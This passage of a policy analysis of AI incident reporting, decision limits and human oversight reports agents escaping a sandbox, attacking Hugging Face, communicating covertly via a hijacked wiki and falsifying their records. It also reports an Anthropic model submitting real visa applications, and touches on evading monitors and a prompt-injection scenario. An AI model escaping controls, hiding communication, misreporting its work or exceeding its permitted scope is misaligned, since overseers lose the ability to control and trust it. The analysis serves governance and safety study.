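California's definition of an incident is also narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but SB 53 sets the same high threshold for such a risk as the FRONTIER Act does. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.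 Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain any of these documents through records requests. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information. Because only a handful of developers are large enough to have such incidents, these reports will either let readers identify the developers involved or be too vague to learn from.

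### What existing reporting systems capture

Medical devices provide the longest record of incident reports about AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI and judged that AI might have contributed to the incidents described in 108. Another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell.

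In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. It is at least as likely that nobody noticed the other devices' mistakes as that they worked perfectly. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but a doctor may not find out for a year that a program overlooked a tumour on a scan, and may then blame the disease. A gradual loss of accuracy is even harder to report, because there is no single event to describe.

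Public databases have a different bias. The AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 2,000 reports by 2024, relies heavily on press coverage. Its entry on the Hugging Face incident, for example, brings together newspaper articles and statements by the companies. The database is useful for learning what can go wrong but not for calculating how often, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without trouble, and small errors, such as a wrongly refused claim for $300, rarely make the news. Regulators of driverless cars, unusually, can compare crash reports with miles driven.

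### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of monitoring because several people and programs detected parts of it early. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents it was testing off the internet and isolated from one another. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

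| Date | What somebody noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team investigated an outage that the agents had caused | The team rebuilt the affected service, and evaluations resumed |
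| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It shut the intruders out and announced the breach |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the breach the next day |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began on 11 July, by which time the victim had dealt with the problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted anomaly detection. OpenAI had enough data, but in May and June it had no rule specifying which observations must reach which person and requiring that person to stop the test or explain why not.

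OpenAI also uses programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring using knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different one. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

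SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to California. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody died or was injured, and the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind. The second reason is debatable, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas this one measured hacking, and some agents did falsify small parts of their own records. Even so, a developer would have to report this only if it decided that the falsification showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

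OpenAI notified the EU authorities. It also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The European Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot judge whether it arrived "without undue delay".

### What an investigation needs

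A report of a few paragraphs could not have explained why the agents behaved as they did. For that, OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they received:

- About 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning, most of them extremely long.
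- A copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.
- Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.
- Free use of an OpenAI model to analyse all this, worth roughly $400,000.

The cost is about $300 per agent's record, excluding salaries. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, and added the rest after the investigators pointed out the limits of that set. The investigators estimated that the full collection held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. They could not run their own searches of OpenAI's systems or question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

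No human could have read so much in the time available, so the investigators relied on AI agents, which made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The analysis also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

OpenAI chose the period investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May observations. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response. METR took no payment other than the model use. It found that, apart from redactions METR disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that a fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about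 being invited back.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. For an incident like this one, the records matter more than the report, because $400,000 of analysis would have found very little if OpenAI had deleted the agents' reasoning after a week.

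### Which incidents to report and which to read first

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It supports letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. The report argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how it triages this information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years.

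The main choice is whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* does too, and also proposes covering events during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious ones. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters. The events OpenAI observed in May were near misses, and a duty to report them would have given an outsider about six weeks to ask questions before the attack.

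*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case, which Anthropic itself reported in October. One of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. The White House responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but federal agencies have so far published only voluntary practices.

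If developers had to report every such event, officials would soon have more reports than they could read. Ranking them by the harm already done would put near misses at the bottom, which defeats the purpose of collecting them. A better ranking would use the damage the same behaviour could do with wider access, and would move a report up if the system is still running or other companies use it. The visa applications did no damage, but that report should rank above one about a chatbot that insulted a thousand people, because an agent that uses a real site when its practice site is broken could do a great deal of damage if the real site belonged to a bank.

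The reporting burden would stay reasonable if developers filed a short form within a day or two of an incident and a full account only for the few cases that officials select. Developers would still need some protection to report candidly. American pilots have reported near misses to NASA since 1976, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports promptly. GovAI suggests a trial of similar protection for AI developers. This protection should not cover liability for the harm itself, because a company could then escape that liability by reporting the incident.

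Size thresholds leave another gap by excluding smaller models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers smaller and openly available models. It cites University of Toronto research showing that such models could run a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No large developer would be monitoring those copies, so reports would have to come from victims and security researchers. California already accepts reports from the public, but only about frontier models.

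### Objections to monitoring

The main reason to monitor AI systems in use is that tests cannot cover everything millions of users will do. The Hugging Face incident supplied some evidence that monitoring finds what tests miss. After it, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Matias and Zhang note that developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered before. Because the records already existed, this evidence also supports the common complaint that companies collect data nobody reads. A duty to keep logs therefore does little unless companies must also search them and name a person who must act on the results.

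Privacy is a more difficult problem. The insurer's logs contain photographs of people's homes, and a chatbot's contain confessions, medical questions and business plans. For routine monitoring, the deployer can keep the originals and send the developer only counts, or a small sample with names removed. An investigation may need the originals. METR could read everything because the records came from test agents. If the agents had been working for customers, someone would have had to choose between a thorough investigation and the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong. Requiring a court's permission for such access would be slow, but better than leaving the choice to the developer.

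Developers fear losing trade secrets to investigators, as they do to auditors. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some technical details. These restrictions did little harm to the report, so limits on publication can work for investigations too. But a regulator holding every leading developer's secrets would be an attractive target for thieves, so it should collect full records only when it has an incident to investigate.

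Harm occurs before anyone reports it, and this objection to monitoring has no complete answer. In the earlier example, an authority that relied on reports would notice the faulty update only after some 200 extra families had been told that a dangerous roof was safe. Shorter deadlines would hardly help, because most of the delay comes before anyone recognises a pattern. Automatic pauses help more. The insurer could set its software to stop assessing roofs after a certain number of confirmed errors, though a false alarm would sometimes make customers wait a few days. That wait is worthwhile when a mistake is easy to correct, but a pause does nothing about harm that is already irreversible.

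## Limits on what an AI system may decide

The insurer's $5,000 ceiling on automatic payments and its rule that an employee must confirm every refusal can prevent mistakes that monitoring would reveal only afterwards. Similar limits already exist in law for therapy, health insurance, credit and weapons. Such limits are harder to write for general-purpose agents, which can attempt almost anything a person can do on a computer.

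### Autonomy, capability and authority

Decision scope is the set of decisions and actions a system is allowed to take without a person's agreement. Capability is what the system is able to do, and autonomy is the extent to which it acts without a person. An insurer's claims software may be able to settle a $50,000 claim correctly, but the insurer can still require a person to approve the settlement first.

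Legal authority is the power to bind somebody else. If an insurer's software promises a customer $50,000, the insurer's internal limit on what the software may offer does not determine whether the insurer must honour the promise. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company may therefore be liable for things it never permitted its software to do.

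In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, separates what an AI agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets a ceiling on how much it may do. They then choose a permission level from A1 to A5 after considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who will answer for mistakes. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where the agent performs single tasks on request, the company should redesign the application before using it.

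The company applied this to two systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of doing this unsupervised, but a person has to approve its consequential actions. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of carrying out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

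The method is sensible, but Zheng and colleagues report no results that would show whether the lower levels prevented mistakes. They call the data system's repairs reversible, but warn that an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data without anyone noticing. Calling a repair reversible can therefore mislead, because people can reverse only the mistakes they find in time.

### Where to draw the limit

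A company or a lawmaker can limit scope along at least six dimensions. For the claims software, the limits might be:

| Dimension | Limit |
|---|---|
| Subject | Storm damage to roofs, but not injuries |
| Size of the stake | Payments of up to $5,000 |
| Reversibility | No decision the insurer cannot undo, such as telling a family that a damaged roof is safe |
| Duration | Permission ends each evening unless an employee renews it |
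| Place | Claims from one state |
| Access to tools | The software can read policies and send payments, but cannot edit customer records |

Ordinary code outside the model can enforce several of these limits, including the payment ceiling and the restrictions on tools. Limits on subject and reversibility are less secure because each case requires interpretation. If the model judges whether a claim concerns storm damage, the limit is only as reliable as the model.

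*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) suggests a rough way to combine some of these dimensions. The paper rates an agent by how much it can change its surroundings and by whether those surroundings are simulated, physical or reached only through people. An agent with a small effect on physical objects gets the same rating as one with a moderate effect through people. The same model can therefore need very different limits depending on what a developer connects it to.

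### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed scales that a regulator could use to describe these limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on how much control the model has over the steps a program takes. The table applies these scales and ExxonMobil's to the claims software, which pays small claims on its own and refers the rest to an employee.

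| Scale | Highest level | Level of the claims software |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model writes and runs new code | 2 of 5: the model chooses between fixed paths |
| Feng and colleagues | The user can only watch or switch the agent off | 4 of 5: the user approves consequential actions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The system does everything without oversight or control | 3, on a scale from 0 to 5: a person makes the critical decisions |
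| Zheng and colleagues | People set policies and agents do the rest | 3 of 5, if the insurer can recover mistaken payments |

A law that banned claims systems "above level 3" would therefore prohibit this software on one scale and allow it on the other three. The scales also barely reflect the stakes of a decision. A program that chooses whether to pay a claim or refer it has the same level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale as one that chooses between two fonts. Lawmakers would do better to name the decision they want to restrict, and use the scales mainly to describe the kind of supervision they expect.

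Some scales let the agent decide when to involve a person. At level 3 of the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), for example, the agent chooses when to hand back control. This is convenient, but it lets the agent set some of its own limits. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier steps.

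One proposal is for an outside body to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a given set of tools in a given setting. The developer would submit an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent stays at or below that level. The assessor would check this by running the agent on test tasks, first without help and then with increasing human help until it succeeded often enough. The amount of help it needed would indicate its level.

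That test would give the same low level to an agent designed to ask for permission and to one that needs help only because it got stuck. With a better model, the second agent might no longer need help, while the first would still have to ask. An assessor should therefore also check what happens when a capable agent tries to proceed without permission.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

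The simplest legal limit forbids AI to make a certain kind of decision. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy. Companies may not offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-keeping. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

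The ban clearly covers a product sold as a therapist, but it is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot that someone confides in. It also applies however well a product performs. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults, in which users' symptoms of depression improved considerably more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial does not show that the chatbot would be safe without supervision, but it is a reason to allow supervised use and review the ban as evidence accumulates.

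There is wide agreement that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. An American bill of 2023 would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. Such statements are useful, but a country has no obvious way to check the software inside another country's command centre.

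Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. An insurer's software can still approve care by itself. This limit saves staff time on easy approvals and protects patients where a mistake would hurt them most. That protection depends on the professional examining each case.

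### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

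The word "solely" leaves a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. When a lender turned down a woman with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

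The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the customer. But it also makes the agency's legal position depend on how its clients behave, which the agency may not know. The Court did not set a percentage at which a score becomes a decision.

Governments have since moved to relax the rule. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if people can obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, with stricter limits for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company may use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

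Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

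Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to make each decision. A retailer could let its CV-screening tool reject applicants automatically and still comply if trained staff could oversee the tool and intervene. Rejected applicants would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for individual review. Applicants are best protected when both laws apply, but until the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, they have only the GDPR.

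### Human judgement over the use of force

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every target, because the directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Many of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

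The flexibility is useful because attacking a tank in an empty desert requires different judgement from attacking one in a city. But governments can interpret "appropriate" as they like. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed firmer rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks. Limits on duration and area help because a commander can predict what a weapon might hit in ten minutes over a known stretch of sea better than in a month over a province.

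Government experts have discussed such rules for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They had a mandate to finish in 2026, with meetings in March and from late August, before the convention's review conference in November. Many states want a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

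### Proposals for general-purpose agents

Weapons rules can name the decision that matters, which is whether to attack. A general-purpose agent makes so many kinds of decision that some researchers would limit its overall autonomy instead. Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their argument has three steps:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
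2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond preset constraints could override whatever control remains.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this danger, because partly autonomous agents can supply most of what people want.

They reached this view by collecting claims about agents from research, product marketing and the news, and sorting the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that greater autonomy increases the risks to safety, privacy and security, though it can also make agents more helpful and efficient. The inventory is careful, but it did not measure how often these harms occur.

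The argument about overriding control has looked stronger since July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The claim about benefits is less secure, because some people value full autonomy for its potential to counteract human error or help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even an AI as capable as a human should remain under some human control.

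It is also unclear what their ban would cover. They write that a fully autonomous agent can go beyond "predefined constraints", but their table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Coding agents do that every day, often inside a restricted environment. A ban based on the table would remove many ordinary tools, while one based on the text might cover only agents whose restrictions have failed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is plausible only under a narrow definition.

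The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) treats autonomy as one of three risk factors. The others are generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence, meaning expert-level skill. A system strong in one factor would need a safety audit before deployment. A system strong in two would need national authorities to approve a numerical limit on its risk of major harm. A system strong in all three would need a formal proof that people can control it, including through a switch that nobody can remove. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, proposes in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, that developers of systems strong in all three should also face strict liability.

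This gives developers a good reason to build systems that are narrow or that wait for instructions. But a customer can sometimes add the missing autonomy with a short program that repeatedly tells a model to take the next step. A developer should qualify for the lighter rules only if it can show that customers cannot easily do this. Requiring formal proof is also very ambitious, because the outside world is hard to describe mathematically.

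Companies have begun to write their own limits. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*). THE Journal reported that month that models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement is valuable because an agent under pressure to finish may treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and training a model on a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

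Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and the public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes.

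The aims are sound but do not yet forbid any particular decision. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement before introducing a dedicated British law, so a binding British limit may take some time.

### A ban on AI that improves AI without people

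Burnham worries most that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Aguirre would forbid systems that can do this, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act described earlier also aims to stop dangerous systems before anyone builds them. The case for a ban is that AI could design each new generation before anyone has finished testing the previous one. If a fault made one model slightly less likely to accept correction, its successors might inherit the fault or make it worse.

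The words "without people" are hard to define. Suppose an agent proposes 500 changes to a model every day, and one researcher approves them all in an eight-hour shift, spending about 58 seconds on each. A person is formally involved, but the agent is in effect directing the work.

Requiring a person to approve every change would probably stop useful work or lead people to approve changes without checking them. Like government approval of internal use, the rule needs a few clear triggers, such as the start of a large training run, the use of a new model to do research, or any change to the controls on the agents themselves. These events are rare enough for people to examine properly. The rule would miss an agent that finds many small improvements without a large training run, so developers would also have to measure how much a model's abilities have changed and stop when the change reaches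 a preset limit.

Critics can fairly object that a ban would also slow safety research, since AI can help test models and find faults. Requiring approval at fixed points would address much of this objection because agents could keep working between approvals.

### Hard cases

A limit on what software may decide has little effect if employees accept whatever it recommends. Frequent agreement alone does not prove that they do, because the recommendations may be good. If a separate check finds that 3 per cent of the software's recommended refusals are wrong, attentive employees should reverse about 3 per cent of them. If they reverse only 0.1 per cent, the software is making nearly all the decisions, and the law should treat it as the decision-maker. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only a quick click before it can earn money by itself is about as risky as one that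 needs no click.

**A large decision can be split into small ones.** The claims software could settle an $18,000 claim through four payments of $4,500, each below its ceiling. Banking law has long addressed a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The insurer can apply its ceiling to the total paid to each customer for each storm. It also needs a daily limit for all customers together, because 2,000 mistaken payments of $4,000 would cost $8 million.

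Most actions, unlike spending, can't be added up in a common unit. Reading a confidential file, compressing it and sending an email are each harmless alone, but together they can leak the file. Mitchell and colleagues warn that apparently safe steps can combine in harmful ways. One answer is to restrict combinations. In October 2025 Meta proposed that an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties: handling input from untrusted sources, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent with all three could read a malicious web page and follow its instruction to send out somebody's files.

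A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile skimming the sea, so navies let some defensive guns fire automatically. The Pentagon's directive exempts certain supervised weapons of this kind from senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases and do not target people. A commander exercises human judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what the gun may operate.

American stockbrokers must have automatic controls that reject orders above preset limits. In August 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and lost some $460 million. No employee could have reviewed those orders one by one, but a working limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped them. When a system acts too fast for people to review each decision, lawmakers should regulate the limits people set in advance and the conditions under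 which the system stops.

### The argument from accountability

People who argue that a human must make a decision often begin with responsibility. If a decision seriously harms someone, somebody should have to answer for it. Software cannot, because it cannot pay damages or feel punishment. Proponents then assume that no person can fairly be held responsible for a decision that no person made, and conclude that a person must make it.

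That last assumption is doubtful for most civil harm. A company can be liable for its software, as Air Canada was, even if nobody chose the particular words or act. Zheng and colleagues also hold the organisation responsible when it delegates authority to an agent. Having an employee check each decision may even make matters worse, if the employee takes the blame for one they had only a few seconds to review.

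The argument is stronger for serious crimes, where guilt normally requires intention or recklessness. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity that nobody intended or could foresee, it might be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander. A commander who uses an unpredictable weapon is arguably already reckless, however. This objection supports banning unpredictable weapons, but not requiring a person to approve every shot.

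### The argument from dignity

Another argument is that a machine should not make decisions that may change or end people's lives, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a human. People facing such decisions deserve to have someone recognise them as individuals. A machine can process facts about a person but cannot understand what it means to lose a child or to die. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued along these lines in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans.

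Critics answer that human institutions often fail this test too. A clerk who rejects a hundred applications in a morning may give none of them much thought, and a bombing is no less cruel because a person chose the target. Someone who expects prejudice from an official might well prefer a machine. The philosopher Erich Riesen goes further, arguing that autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war could spare soldiers the moral and psychological harm of killing.

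These replies weaken the claim that human decisions always respect dignity, but not the claim that some decisions should be made by a person who can understand their meaning. The argument seems strongest for killing and criminal punishment. For a roof claim, a customer probably cares most about getting a correct answer, reasons for it and someone to appeal to. A right to human review afterward, as in Article 22, would provide most of that.

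### The argument from irreversible error

The most practical argument for these limits is that every system makes mistakes, some mistakes can't be undone, and a person may catch a mistake in time. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

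But a person can also spoil a correct decision. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. If all errors cost the same, review reduces the total only when

ec > (1 − e)f

which is the same as e > f/(c + f). Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of errors and spoils 1 per cent of correct decisions. Review helps if the machine is wrong more than about 1.6 per cent of the time. With a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, review cuts the error rate to 4.9 per cent. With one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer raises it to about 1.4 per cent. As machines improve, a rule that once protected people can begin to harm them.

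Human intervention can make an automated system's results worse. In 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system instructed one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller disagrees. Feng and colleagues accept that intervention can also do harm when the information is too complex for the user to understand.

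Supporters of machine decisions add that software does not get tired, hungry or irritable. Mitchell and colleagues agree that this could make treatment more consistent, but point out that language models can give different answers to similar cases and that treating everyone alike may fail people who need more help. Consistency also spreads mistakes, because a fault in widely used software can cause the same kind of claim to be wrongly refused everywhere, while a careless employee affects only the claims they handle.

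When one kind of error is much worse than the other, requiring a person to confirm only the more harmful action is worthwhile even if the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, as long as that action can wait. If a person must confirm only an insurer's refusals, a careless reviewer may approve some bad claims, which costs the insurer money, but cannot leave another family without a roof. If a person must confirm a nuclear launch, most of that person's mistakes cause delay, which is usually far better than a mistaken attack. California's rule on health care has the same one-sided structure.

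## Whether human oversight works

Most limits on an AI system's decisions rely on a person who must approve its actions or can stop it. At the insurer, that person is the employee who confirms each refusal. Recent experiments suggest that people in this role miss many more mistakes than rule-makers assume, although some arrangements help considerably.

### What a reviewer needs

To protect policyholders, the employee needs to know what hail does to a roof tile and which mistakes the software tends to make. They also need time to look at the photographs. A self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. The employee needs the authority to pay a claim that the software refused, without first persuading a manager. They also need a reason to be careful.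 If their bonus depends on closing claims quickly, they lose money by checking them.

Human reviewers must also add something to the software's assessment. An employee who looks at the same photographs as the software but interprets them less accurately will overturn many correct refusals. Phoning the customer, however, may reveal that the roof was new last year, information that was not available to the software.

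### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes different tasks comparable, but did worse than whichever performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

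When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. For identifying birds in photographs, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

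Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the data may be wrong.

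These averages fit the earlier calculation, in which review does more harm than good once the machine is accurate enough, but they do not measure the worst errors separately. People and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For example, the insurer might let the software assess the photographs while the employee talks to the customer.

### Accepting wrong advice

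Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

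Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of the other doctors.

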